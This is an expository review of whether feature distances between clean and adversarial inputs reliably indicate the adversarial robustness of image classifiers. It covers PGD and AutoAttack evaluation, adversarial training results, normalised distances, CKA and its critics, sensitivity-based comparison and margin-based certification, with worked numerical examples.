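# Do feature distances between clean and adversarial inputs show how robust a model is?

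## Adversarial inputs, features and the claim to be judged

An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Researchers have studied such inputs mostly with image classifiers, networks that assign a picture to one class from a fixed list. They usually test on two collections of labelled pictures: CIFAR-10, which has 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has full-size photographs in 1,000 classes.

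In a CIFAR-10 picture of a horse, every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255. If an attacker changes each value by at most 8, people will usually still see a horse, perhaps a slightly grainy one, but a network trained on ordinary pictures may output "frog". One such network on the public leaderboard RobustBench classifies 94.78% of the clean (unaltered) CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly, but 0.0% when they are attacked within this limit.

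Some researchers look inside the network for a measure of this weakness. A classifier f gives an input x one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. We can write f(x) = h(g(x)). The feature extractor g computes the features, a vector of activations at a chosen layer, usually the last before the output. The head h, often a single linear layer, turns that vector into scores. The feature distance is the distance between the clean input's features, g(x), and the adversarial input's features, g(x + δ), where δ is the attacker's change to the input. Its value depends on the norm, the layer and the attack.

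### Attacks and what they can establish

A threat model is the set Δ of changes an attacker may make. The horse example uses the most common kind, an L-infinity limit, which caps the change to each pixel value. Researchers write the example's limit as 8/255 because they rescale pixel values to between 0 and 1. An L2 limit instead caps the Euclidean length of the whole change, so an attacker can concentrate most of the change on a few pixels.

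Clean accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly without an attack. The ideal measure of robustness, as *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021) defines it, is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly under every change in Δ. Nobody can compute this share for a network of useful size, since the problem is NP-hard even for very shallow networks. Researchers instead report robust accuracy as the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack they tried.

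The basic attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It needs full access to the model and the correct label y, and it uses a loss L that is high when the model gives y a low probability. It runs as follows:

1. Pick a random starting change δ inside Δ.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to δ. For each pixel value, its sign tells whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss.
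3. Move every pixel value by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If any value has now moved further than the threat model allows, pull it back to the limit.
5. Repeat from the second step.

In symbols, one round is

δ_new = proj_Δ( δ + α · sign(∇_δ L(f(x + δ), y)) )

where proj_Δ is the pulling back. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, use ten rounds with α = 2/255 when they train models. Ten such steps in one direction would carry a pixel 20/255 from its original value, so the pulling back matters.

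PGD is a local search, and it can fail even when a model is not robust, because the step size is wrong or there are too few rounds. The slope that the search follows may also be hidden, which is known as gradient masking. AutoAttack, the standard test on RobustBench, guards against these failures by combining four attacks with different weaknesses. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One uses the ordinary cross-entropy loss, whose slope can nearly vanish when a model's scores are very large. The other uses a loss built on differences between scores, which stays the same when all the scores are multiplied by a constant. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong class. The fourth, Square Attack, only queries the model's output and uses no gradients, so gradient masking does not stop it. Each attack runs only on the inputs for which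 the earlier attacks failed. AutoAttack was still the standard tool in September 2026, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026).

Even so, robust accuracy under any attack is only an upper bound on true robustness. A successful attack proves that some change fools the model, but a failed attack doesn't rule one out, because a better search might have found it. One model in the collection by Croce and colleagues scored 18.50% under AutoAttack, and its score fell to 7.40% when they ran Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of one.

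The same thing happens near the top of the table. MeanSparse, which adds a feature-filtering step to an already robust network, scored 75.28% on CIFAR-10 under plain AutoAttack, which would make it the best model there. When evaluators attacked it using a smooth approximation of the step that obstructed the gradients, the score dropped to 73.10%, which puts it second. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a survey of 186 robust models, still gives 75.28% as the top score, so it helps to check which leaderboard column a quoted score comes from. RobustBench tracks the lowest score any attack has produced for each model, while noting that attacks tailored to one defence take a lot of time and cannot be standardised.

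Certification methods prove that no allowed change to a given input can alter the model's prediction. This gives a lower bound on robustness, which is often far below the true value.

### Adversarial training and the current records

The main defence is adversarial training: generate adversarial inputs against the model as it learns, and train on those. Its objective is a minimum over a maximum,

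min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_{δ ∈ Δ} L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

where θ stands for the network's weights and E for the average over the training data. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, and PGD solves it approximately for each batch of pictures. The outer minimum is the trainer's: adjust the weights so that the loss on those worst cases falls. The attack then starts afresh against the new weights. Since PGD may miss the true maximum, the procedure carries no guarantee against stronger attacks.

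Adversarial training also takes more computation. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that, with a ten-step attack, each training iteration takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Their best model was trained on 300 million synthetic images and leads the CIFAR-10 table in the April 2026 copy of the leaderboard. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists it first in June.

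The highest ImageNet accuracy under AutoAttack reported here is 71.0%, measured on 5,000 test images. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) reached it in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* by training a one-billion-parameter network on about a billion web images. This result is not from the RobustBench leaderboard, where the best ImageNet model in the May 2026 copy has 59.68%.

| Data and threat model | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
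|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16, Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16, best listed by RobustBench | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | Swin-L, best listed by RobustBench | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | ViT-g/14, Wang, Li and colleagues | 83.9% | 71.0% |

These records are old for AI. Bunzel notes in July 2026 that the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024. The scores also depend heavily on the threat model. The ImageNet network that scores 71.0% in the table was trained against L-infinity attacks only. It scores 70.4% under an L2 limit and 46.7% under an L1 limit, which caps the sum of all the pixel changes.

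A robust accuracy of 100% is not a sensible ceiling either. Threat models rest on the assumption that no allowed change alters what the picture shows, and at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 this sometimes fails. In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the attacked pictures that had fooled their best model, and estimated that the original label no longer fits roughly 10% of adversarial data. One of their examples is a picture labelled "horse" that people no longer call a horse. Human accuracy would then level off near 90%, about where their extrapolation for ever larger models and datasets levels off.

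Robustness also reduces clean accuracy. Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar architecture and found average losses ranging from 3.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 under the L2 limit to 17.5 on CIFAR-100, the 100-class version.

### The claim in three links

Against this background, some researchers read a small feature distance as a sign of robustness, and some take a shrinking gap between training and validation loss as part of the same improvement. Spelled out, the reasoning has three links:

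1. As the gap between training loss and validation loss narrows, the distance between clean and adversarial features gets smaller.
2. A smaller feature distance means that the model is less sensitive to perturbations.
3. Therefore either quantity, the loss gap or the feature distance, can stand in for an attack-based test.

Researchers tend to argue for these links separately, and support for one does not carry the rest. The link from feature distance to sensitivity has the most obvious appeal. The head receives nothing but the features, so if an attack leaves them exactly where they were, the prediction cannot change. What happens when they move a little is less clear, because it depends on the head too. The link from loss gap to feature distance is looser from the start. Validation loss on clean inputs measures how well a model handles new ordinary pictures, and the ordinarily trained network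 with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy handled those very well. (One can also measure both losses on adversarial inputs, which gives a different gap.)

People want a stand-in for attack-based tests partly because these tests are slow. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, timed AutoAttack at 5.4 hours for 1,000 inputs on a single large ImageNet model. Limited computing power can lead people to test on fewer inputs. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* used only a quarter of the CIFAR test images for this reason, and its figures came out about half a point above the leaderboard's. An attack-based test also needs the correct answer for every input, and an outside auditor may have no labelled data from the model's own task. A feature distance needs no labels, and it can be computed even for networks that have no classification head. AutoAttack shows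 only whether the model classifies each image correctly, not where in the network an error arises, whereas one can compute a feature distance at every layer.

Feature distances can usefully be compared with other proxies for robustness. Wang, Luo and colleagues propose one that compares the edges in an image with the pixels to which the model's loss is most sensitive. It ranked 14 models in 18.2 seconds. Across eight test conditions with unlabelled public images, it put 83.72% of model pairs in the same order as an attack-based ranking. They recommend it as a first screening before a full attack.

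Measuring a feature distance reduces computation less than that comparison might suggest, because it still requires an attack to produce the adversarial input. An attack that uses less computation also tends to find smaller feature shifts, which makes the model look more robust than it is. Attack-based accuracy, which feature distance was supposed to replace, has the same weakness. Only the loss gap on clean inputs requires no attack.

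### Four uses of a feature distance

How much this matters depends on how the distance is used, and proving robustness is the most demanding use. It requires the worst-case feature distance, which is the largest shift that any input change within the threat model can cause, and a calculation of how far the features can shift before the head's prediction changes. A PGD attack gives the shift from only one such change, and the worst case can be much larger.

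Feature distance can be used to rank models if those with smaller distances generally have higher robust accuracy, even if the distance proves nothing about a single input. But raw distances are hard to compare across architectures because features can differ greatly in magnitude and dimension, so a distance of 3 may be large in one architecture and trivial in another.

Someone monitoring training compares a network with its own earlier versions, so the architecture stays the same, though the scale of the features can still drift as the weights change. During adversarial training, measuring the distances takes almost no extra computation because the adversarial inputs already exist. However, those inputs come from the attack the network is being trained to resist, and a network that resists only that attack will still show small distances on them.

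One diagnostic use of feature distances is to locate the layer where an attack takes effect. A researcher follows one clean input and its adversarial version through the network and looks for the layer at which their features diverge. This can be informative even if feature distances turn out to be useless for ranking models, because it compares only one pair of inputs within one network. It requires a way to compare distances between layers of different width and scale.

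## How to measure the distance between clean and adversarial features

Computing a feature distance requires choosing a layer, a norm, a normalisation method and a perturbation. Each choice can change which of two models looks more robust. With some choices, the distance can also shrink while every prediction stays the same, so it is hard to interpret a reported distance without knowing all four.

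### Layer and norm

Researchers usually take the features from the last layer before the output, as *Revisiting the Relation between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) does. If they choose an earlier layer, all the remaining layers act as the head. These layers are not linear, so it is harder to tell how a shift of a given size affects the prediction.

Many image networks produce a grid of feature vectors, one for each region of the picture, and average the grid into a single vector near the end. If an attack only moves some activation from the left side of the grid to the right, the distance between clean and adversarial features is large before the averaging and zero after it, and "the last layer" could mean either place.

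The usual norm is L2, the ordinary Euclidean length of the shift:

d(x, δ) = ‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖₂ = √( Σ_j [g_j(x + δ) − g_j(x)]² )

where j runs over the features. This choice is separate from the norm in the threat model, so one can cap the pixel changes with an L-infinity limit and still measure the features with L2.

L2 distance adds up many small shifts. ResNet-18, a widely used image network, has 512 features before its output. If each of them moves by 0.1, the L2 distance is 2.26. It is also 2.26 if one feature moves by 2.26 and the other 511 stay still. The L-infinity norm, which is the largest single shift, is 0.1 in the first case and 2.26 in the second. L2 is useful in practice for models with a linear head because, if the head's weights are known, it limits how far any score can change.

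### Scale and offset

L2 distance depends on the scale of the features, which is partly arbitrary. For example, suppose a network has two features and two classes, and its head uses the first feature as the score for "horse" and the second as the score for "frog". A clean picture has features (4, 3), so the network outputs "horse". Its adversarial version has features (3, 4), so the network outputs "frog". The L2 distance between the two feature vectors is √2, or about 1.41.

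If we divide all the features by 10 and multiply the head's weights by 10, the features become (0.4, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.4), while the scores are still 4 and 3. The network is exactly as easy to fool as before, but the L2 distance has fallen to 0.14.

Two common measures avoid this problem. Relative L2 distance divides the shift by the length of the clean feature vector:

relative L2 = ‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖₂ / ‖g(x)‖₂

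Cosine distance depends only on the angle between the two vectors:

cosine distance = 1 − g(x) · g(x + δ) / ( ‖g(x)‖₂ ‖g(x + δ)‖₂ )

Both measures stay the same when the features shrink tenfold, but they are misleading when all the features share a large offset. For example, we can add 100 to both features for every input and subtract 100 from both scores through the head's bias, the constant that the head adds to each score. The features become (104, 103) and (103, 104), while the scores remain 4 and 3.

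| Version of the network | L2 | Relative L2 | Cosine distance | Prediction under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.41 | 0.28 | 0.04 | frog |
| Features divided by 10, head weights multiplied by 10 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.04 | frog |
| 100 added to each feature, subtracted in the bias | 1.41 | 0.0097 | 0.00005 | frog |

A large enough constant offset added to every feature vector would bring relative L2 and cosine distance arbitrarily close to zero. Subtracting the average clean feature vector from both the clean and the adversarial features before measuring removes this offset. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) uses a centred cosine similarity to compare language models fine-tuned on clean and on noisy data. With adversarial inputs, one has to subtract the same average from both sets, because centring each set on its own average would also remove any shift that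 the attack causes in all inputs.

Another option is to divide the L2 distance by the typical distance between the clean features of two different pictures. Both the tenfold rescaling and the offset then cancel, and the result is easy to interpret. A value of 0.5 means that the attack moves a picture's features half as far as the typical distance between the features of two clean pictures.

Relative distance is still partly arbitrary. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) point out that multiplying the features by any invertible matrix, and the next layer's weights by its inverse, leaves the output unchanged. Such a matrix can stretch some directions and not others. In the example, stretching the part that the two vectors have in common by a factor of 10 gives (35.5, 34.5) and (34.5, 35.5). The relative L2 distance drops from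 0.28 to 0.03, but the scores stay the same if the head's weights are adjusted to match.

However, trained networks do not seem to use this freedom at random. Kornblith's group found that networks trained from different random starts develop similar large principal components, the directions along which features vary most. The scale of a direction therefore carries some information, and comparing two training runs of the same architecture is safer than the algebra alone implies. The comparison still assumes that the two runs have similar feature scales, which should be checked, most simply by comparing the lengths of their clean feature vectors and the sizes of their heads' weights.

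### Which perturbation

The worst-case feature distance for an input x is

d_max(x) = max_{δ ∈ Δ} ‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖₂

The distance found with any single attack, however strong, is only a lower bound on d_max. The usual attacks, such as PGD, are designed to maximize the loss rather than the feature shift, and a perturbation that increases the loss can reduce the shift.

Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani (2026), in *Beyond Activation Alignment*, give the formula that shows why. Let J(x) be the Jacobian, a table of the rates at which each feature changes with each pixel value. For a small step of length ε in a direction v,

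‖g(x + εv) − g(x)‖₂² ≈ ε² vᵀ M(x) v, with M(x) = J(x)ᵀ J(x)

so the shift depends on the direction of the step as well as its length. Suppose a tiny network has two pixel values and two features. The first feature changes at rate 1 with the first pixel, the second feature changes at rate 10 with the second pixel, and the head uses only the first feature. Under an L2 limit of 0.1, an attack on the loss spends its whole budget on the first pixel and shifts the features by 0.1. The worst-case distance is 1.0, ten times as large. The loss attack has done its own job perfectly and still misses 90% of the possible shift.

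The example also shows that a large worst-case distance does not always mean the model is fragile, since the head does not use the feature that moves most. A proof of robustness still needs d_max, but the loss attack can show what happens to the features when an attack succeeds. The two numbers do not belong in the same table because they measure different things.

One can search for d_max by running PGD to maximize the feature distance instead of the loss. The search must start from a random point, because the distance is zero at δ = 0 and its slope there gives no direction. This version needs no label, but like ordinary PGD it can miss the maximum.

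In a related search, Klabunde and colleagues started with a picture from one class and adjusted it to minimise the relative L2 distance between its features and those of a target picture from another class. They set no limit on how much the picture could change. For ordinary networks, the result looked almost identical to the starting picture, so changes that people barely notice can move the features most of the way to those of another class. For robust networks, the result contained visible parts of the target, such as the fins and texture of a fish.

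Random noise is a poor substitute for any of these searches because a model's feature distances can be tiny under noise even when they are large under attack. For example, a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. If the features respond to changes in only one direction in that 3,072-dimensional space, the root-mean-square shift from a random step is about 1/55 (1/√3072) of the shift from a step of the same length in that direction.

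### Centred kernel alignment

The distances so far compare one input with its own adversarial version. Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares two whole sets of features. Kornblith and colleagues introduced it as a way to find which layers correspond in networks that have different widths or started from different random weights, and researchers have since applied it to clean and adversarial features as well. For that purpose, it works as follows:

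1. Run n clean inputs through the network and store their features as the rows of a matrix X. Store the features of the adversarial versions in Y, in the same order.
2. Subtract from every column its own average, separately in X and in Y.
3. Compute the dot product of every pair of rows in X. This gives an n-by-n table of how similar the clean inputs are to one another. Do the same for Y.
4. Treat the two tables as long vectors and take the cosine of the angle between them.

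With a little algebra, this becomes the formula for linear CKA:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖_F² / ( ‖XᵀX‖_F ‖YᵀY‖_F )

where ‖·‖_F is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1, and researchers who want a distance use 1 − CKA. There is no CKA for a single input, because the score rests on the relations among inputs.

Multiplying all features by a constant, adding a constant vector to them or rotating them does not change CKA, so it passes the two tests that L2 and cosine distance failed. But if an attack shifts all features by the same vector or rotates them together, CKA does not measure that change.

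This example uses four inputs with two features each. The head uses only the first feature, and outputs "horse" if it is above zero and "frog" otherwise. The clean features are (−3, 0), (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (3, 0), and the head correctly classifies the first two as frogs and the last two as horses. The table shows three things an attack might do.

| Effect of the attack on the features | Mean L2 distance | Linear CKA | Still correct |
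|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 4 to the first feature of every input | 4 | 1 | 2 of 4 |
| Flips the sign of the first feature of every input | 4 | 1 | 0 of 4 |
| Moves the third input from (1, 0) to (1, 100) | 25 | 0.07 | 4 of 4 |

When the attack adds the same amount everywhere, the centring in step 2 removes it. When it flips every sign, the dot products stay the same, because (−a)(−b) = ab. In both cases CKA is exactly 1, the score for identical features, even though every prediction is wrong in the second case. In the last row, CKA falls almost to zero although no prediction changes. L2 distance also gives a false alarm there, but it detects the two harmful changes that CKA misses.

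Kornblith and colleagues designed CKA to ignore rotation and reordering because two networks can learn the same features in a different order or a rotated form, each with a head fitted to its own version. This is often useful for comparing separately trained models. But a clean input and its adversarial version pass through the same head, which does not rotate along with the features. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* notes that a pure rotation leaves CKA near 1 however low the cosine similarity falls. CKA can therefore hide the entire effect of an attack on a single model.

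*POUR* (Le, Peng and colleagues, 2025) proves that if two centred sets of features approach each other in L2 distance, their CKA approaches 1. The converse is false, because flipping the sign of every feature in one of two identical sets leaves their CKA at 1 but increases the L2 distance between them.

CKA also responds weakly to modest changes. *AttnDiff* (2026), which uses CKA to tell whether one language model derives from another, contains the bound

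1 − CKA ≤ 2ε²

where ε is the relative change in the centred table of dot products. If an attack changes the table by 10%, CKA is still at least 0.98. A reported CKA of 0.98 between clean and adversarial features may sound like near-perfect stability, but it is compatible with a change large enough to matter for inputs near a class boundary.

Small samples push the score up further. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) shows that CKA tends to 1 even for unrelated random matrices when the features far outnumber the inputs. For independent random features, a short calculation gives an expected score of about p/(p + n), with p features and n inputs. With 512 features, that is 0.84 for 100 inputs and 0.05 for 10,000. When an attack is slow, people are tempted to use few inputs, and the inflated CKA then makes the model look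 more robust than it is.

The usual correction for bias in CKA replaces the quantities inside its formula with unbiased estimates. According to *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a corrected value near zero means no more agreement than chance would give. The corrected ratio is still biased, because CKA has no unbiased estimator, as *Centered Kernel Distance* (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2026) shows. That paper also studies a related distance that has one. In practice, a large sample helps most. When *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) compared image models on ImageNet, most versions of CKA stabilized by 10,000 images, but a version that gives weight only to very close neighbours needed 30,000.

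### Criticism of CKA and the replies

Several groups have tested whether CKA tracks what a network can do. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, wanted a measure to be sensitive to changes that affect a network's function and insensitive to changes that don't. They took the last layer of BERT, an early language model, and deleted its principal components one at a time, starting with the smallest. Their threshold for a noticeable difference was the distance between two BERT models that differ only in their random initialization.

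CKA distance did not cross that threshold until they had deleted 97% of the components. By then, a linear classifier trained on the features had dropped from 80% to 63% accuracy on a two-way sentiment task, where guessing gives 50%. The orthogonal Procrustes distance did better. It rotates one set of features to fit the other as closely as possible and measures what is left over:

Procrustes(X, Y) = min_R ‖XR − Y‖_F, where R is a rotation or reflection

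It crossed its threshold at about 85% of components, when accuracy had fallen to 70%.

CKA uses squared products, so the directions in which features vary most dominate it. If features spread ten times as far in one direction as in another, deleting the weaker direction lowers CKA only from 1 to 0.99995. An attack that works through directions in which clean features hardly vary could therefore do great damage while lowering CKA by a similarly small amount.

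Ding and colleagues also tested whether feature distances predict robustness to corrupted images. They trained 100 small image networks from different random starts and compared each network's feature distance from the best one with the gap in their accuracy on CIFAR-10 pictures with noise, altered contrast and 17 other corruptions. The average rank correlation was close to zero, at 0.06 for Procrustes and 0.04 for CKA. These corruptions are not adversarial, and the features came from clean pictures, but the result gives little reason to expect similarity scores to track robustness by default.

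Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, attacked from the other side and showed that CKA can collapse when nothing important has changed. If one moves a subset S, containing a share ρ of at most half the inputs, very far in any one direction, linear CKA with the original features tends to

ρ/(1 − ρ) · ‖mean of S‖² / (mean of ‖x‖²) · √D

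where x runs over the original centred features and D, between 1 and the number of features, measures how many directions they effectively occupy. In the four-input example this gives 1/3 · 1/5 · 1 = 0.067, which matches the last row of the table. With tens of thousands of inputs and one outlier, ρ is tiny and so is the limit.

One experiment used a network trained on CIFAR-10. Moving part of its features in a direction that did not cross the boundaries between classes lowered CKA to nearly 0, yet a single linear classifier still got over 90% of both the original and the altered features right. Another experiment retrained a network to produce chosen patterns of CKA scores between its layers, including the outlines of a Christmas tree and a carrot. Its accuracy stayed between 85.3% and 85.7%, compared with 85.9% originally.

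The group advises using several measures together, but does not conclude that people should drop CKA. It notes that many applications may never encounter the changes that cause problems. This caution seems right for ordinary comparisons between models. But an adversary chooses the change deliberately, so the rarity of such changes in practice is a weaker defence of CKA here.

Another reply is that critics expect the wrong thing from CKA. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) summarises earlier work showing that CKA, Procrustes and related scores measure whether the best linear readouts of two sets of features agree, and says that nobody intended them to prove that two networks work in the same way. In the example with the flipped signs, a new head fitted to the flipped features would classify all four inputs correctly, so a CKA of 1 reasonably reflects what a new head could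 extract. But a deployed model has to classify adversarial inputs with the head it already has.

### When robust models look alike

Klabunde and colleagues followed the advice to use several measures when they tested a 2022 claim by Jones and colleagues that robust networks trained for the same task all become highly similar. That claim relied heavily on CKA. Klabunde and colleagues added three measures: Procrustes, a score for how many of each input's ten nearest neighbours two models share, and a score that compares the topology of the two sets of features. Their networks were adversarially trained with L2 limits from 0 to 3 on ImageNet and from 0 to 1 on CIFAR-10.

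On ImageNet, all four measures rose with robustness, which suggests that the earlier finding was not an artefact of CKA. The choice of data mattered more than the choice of measure. On CIFAR-10 and on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, only the nearest-neighbour score correlated significantly with robustness for ordinary pictures.

This study compares different models on the same inputs, not clean and adversarial inputs in the same model, so finding that two robust models have similar features does not show that either model's features change little under attack. All four measures also give the same score after a rotation, reflection, rescaling or common shift, so their agreement does not resolve the shift and sign-flip problems.

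Comparisons between models show that similar features can still lead to different predictions, depending on the head. On ImageNet, the features of robust models grew more alike while their predictions agreed less often. Inputs on which two models disagreed had slightly more similar features than the rest, by every measure except the nearest-neighbour score. When Klabunde and colleagues replaced the heads of the most robust models with freshly trained ones, agreement rose, so the disagreement had come largely from the heads, although the new heads lost some accuracy and robustness. Within a single model, too, a small difference between clean and adversarial features can change the prediction if the head magnifies it.

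### Comparing sensitivity instead of features

Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani propose to compare how strongly two models' features react to small input changes, instead of comparing the features themselves. They choose K directions in which the input may change and average the matrix M(x) over many inputs, restricted to those directions. The result is a K-by-K matrix for each model. Its diagonal entries give the average squared rate at which the features move along each direction. For two models with matrices A and B, the distance and the resulting score, which they call S-RAS, are

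d = ‖log(A^(−1/2) B A^(−1/2))‖_F / √K, S-RAS = e^(−d)

Adding a small constant to the diagonals first ensures that the inverses exist. If B is twice A, so that one model's squared shifts are twice as large in every direction, S-RAS is 0.5. It is also 0.5 if A is twice B, so you can't tell from the score alone which model is more sensitive.

Adding a constant to the features does not affect this approach, because a constant has no slope. Nor do the subset shifts of Davari and colleagues, provided each shift is constant around its input. Rescaling does affect it. Dividing one model's features by 10 divides its matrix by 100 and lowers S-RAS from 1 to 0.01, without changing any prediction. A variant of the score cancels the scale by dividing each matrix by its total. However, this also discards the overall level of sensitivity, which is what someone interested in robustness would most like to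 know.

As a basic check, Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani tested whether each measure could match corresponding layers in ten small CIFAR-10 networks, the task CKA was designed for. Linear CKA was right 94.4% of the time, compared with 93.8% for S-RAS using 768 directions and 66.0% for Procrustes.

They then tested ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 in four ways: ordinary training, adversarial training with PGD, and the related methods TRADES and MART. TRADES penalises differences between the model's outputs on clean and adversarial inputs, and MART puts more weight on inputs that the model gets wrong. The researchers used the sensitivity matrices of some models to derive smooth image warps that should affect one group more than the other. They applied these warps to new pictures and held-out models, and measured how differently the margins of the two groups responded.

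| Pair of training methods | Separation |
|---|---|
| Ordinary and PGD | 0.99 |
| Ordinary and TRADES | 1.22 |
| Ordinary and MART | 1.14 |
| PGD and TRADES | 0.28 |
| TRADES and MART | 0.22 |
| PGD and MART | −0.01 |

The warps separated ordinary models from robust ones clearly, and better than random warps or warps to which both groups were sensitive. They did not separate PGD models from MART models. CKA allows no equivalent test because it doesn't produce input directions to try.

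Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani also compared S-RAS directly with two versions of CKA and other measures, using each to assign held-out models to a training method by their distance from known examples. They call the separation "already strong for several metrics", so they base their argument on the warps and do not claim that S-RAS beat CKA at telling the training methods apart. The task is also easier than judging robustness, since a measure can sort models by training method without ranking them by robust accuracy.

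## When a small feature shift rules out a changed prediction

If a network's head is linear, one can calculate how far its features must move before the prediction can change. This calculation is the best support for reading a small feature distance as a sign of robustness. But it requires the margin and the head's weights, which a feature distance doesn't include.

### The guarantee for a linear head

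A linear head has a weight vector w_k and a bias b_k for each class k, and the score of that class is w_k · g(x) + b_k. Suppose the network correctly predicts class c for a clean input x. Its margin over a rival class k is the difference between the two scores:

m_k(x) = (w_c − w_k) · g(x) + b_c − b_k

An attack shifts the features by s = g(x + δ) − g(x). The biases stay the same, so the new margin is

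m_k(x + δ) = m_k(x) + (w_c − w_k) · s

The prediction can change only if this falls to zero or below for some rival. The size of a dot product never exceeds the product of the two lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), so the shift lowers the margin by at most ‖w_c − w_k‖₂ · ‖s‖₂. The margin therefore stays positive as long as ‖s‖₂ is smaller than m_k(x) / ‖w_c − w_k‖₂. To cover every change in the threat model and every rival class, we need

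d_max(x) < min_{k ≠ c} m_k(x) / ‖w_c − w_k‖₂

where d_max(x) is the worst-case feature distance. The right-hand side is the straight-line distance from the clean features to the nearest boundary, the place where the correct class ties with a rival.

The rival class with the nearest boundary may not have the second-highest score. If one rival scores 1 below the predicted class and its weight difference has length 1, its boundary is at distance 1. If another scores 2 below but its weight difference has length 4, its boundary is at distance 0.5.

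In the earlier example with features (4, 3) for a horse, the margin over "frog" is 1 and the weight difference is (1, −1), which has length 1.41. The boundary is therefore 0.71 away, and the attack moved the features by 1.41, twice as far as necessary. Rescaling the features changes both distances by the same factor, so the ratio stays at 2, which makes it easier to interpret than the feature distance alone.

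### Direction and margin

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because it assumes the features move straight towards the boundary. Suppose the weight difference is (1, 0), so the head compares the two classes on the first feature only. The table shows the effect of three shifts.

| Margin before | Shift | Length of shift | Distance to boundary | Margin after | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
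| 2 | (0, 5) | 5 | 2 | 2 | unchanged |
| 0.5 | (−0.6, 0) | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | changed |
| 2 | (−0.6, 0) | 0.6 | 2 | 1.4 | unchanged |

The shift of length 5 is more than twice the distance to the boundary, so the guarantee does not apply. The prediction still stays the same, because the features move parallel to the boundary and the margin remains 2. The shift of length 0.6 changes the prediction when the margin is 0.5, but not when the margin is 2, where the guarantee covers it. Ranking these cases by feature distance would put the harmless shift of length 5 first, far above the shift that changes the prediction.

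The change in the margin is ‖w_c − w_k‖₂ · ‖s‖₂ · cos θ, where s is the feature shift and θ is the angle between s and the weight difference w_c − w_k. The feature distance is only one of these factors, ‖s‖₂.

In real networks, features can often shift in many directions without changing the prediction. A ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 has 512 features but only ten weight vectors, whose differences span at most nine dimensions. A shift of any size within the other 503 dimensions leaves every margin unchanged. If the features shifted in a random direction, the nine dimensions would contain on average 9/512, or 1.8%, of the shift's squared length. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the weight differences can span all 512 dimensions. If they do, every shift changes some margin, though it may be a margin between two classes that the model wouldn't predict either way.

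With a linear head, measuring only the part of the feature shift that lies along each weight difference gives the exact change in each margin. But the network's scores before and after the attack already give that change, so for a single known attack, the feature distance adds no information about whether the prediction changes.

The guarantee cannot be improved using only the length of the shift, because a shift as long as the distance to the boundary and pointing straight at it produces a tie. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) shows something similar for changes to the input, where the usual margin certificate is the best possible if only a limit on the network's sensitivity is known.

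### Why one attack cannot establish the guarantee

The condition requires d_max, but an attack finds only a lower bound on it. If the boundary is 0.5 away and PGD shifts the features by 0.3, another allowed change might still shift them by 0.6. A proof needs a guaranteed upper bound on d_max, as *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) points out for certification in general.

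The standard way to get such a number is through a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how far a function's output can move per unit of movement in its input. If the feature extractor has Lipschitz constant L_g and the attacker can change the input by at most ε in L2 norm, then d_max is at most L_g · ε. The prediction is then safe if

ε < m_k(x) / ( L_g · ‖w_c − w_k‖₂ ) for every rival k

Researchers often apply the same argument to the whole network. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of networks designed for certification, gives the certified radius as M / (L√2), where M is the smallest margin and L is the Lipschitz constant of the vector of scores. The √2 is the length of the vector (1, −1), which raises one score and lowers another by the same amount. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) gives a version for other norms.

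A large margin, like a small feature distance, does not show on its own that a model is robust. The certified radius is 0.35 with a margin of 0.5 and L = 1, but only 0.035 with a margin of 5 and L = 100. *Lipschitz Thinking* also concludes that a large margin indicates robustness only when the Lipschitz constant is known to be small.

These radii are small compared with common threat models. If all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image change by 8/255, the change has an L2 norm of 1.74. An L2 certificate would need at least that radius to cover the whole L-infinity threat model.

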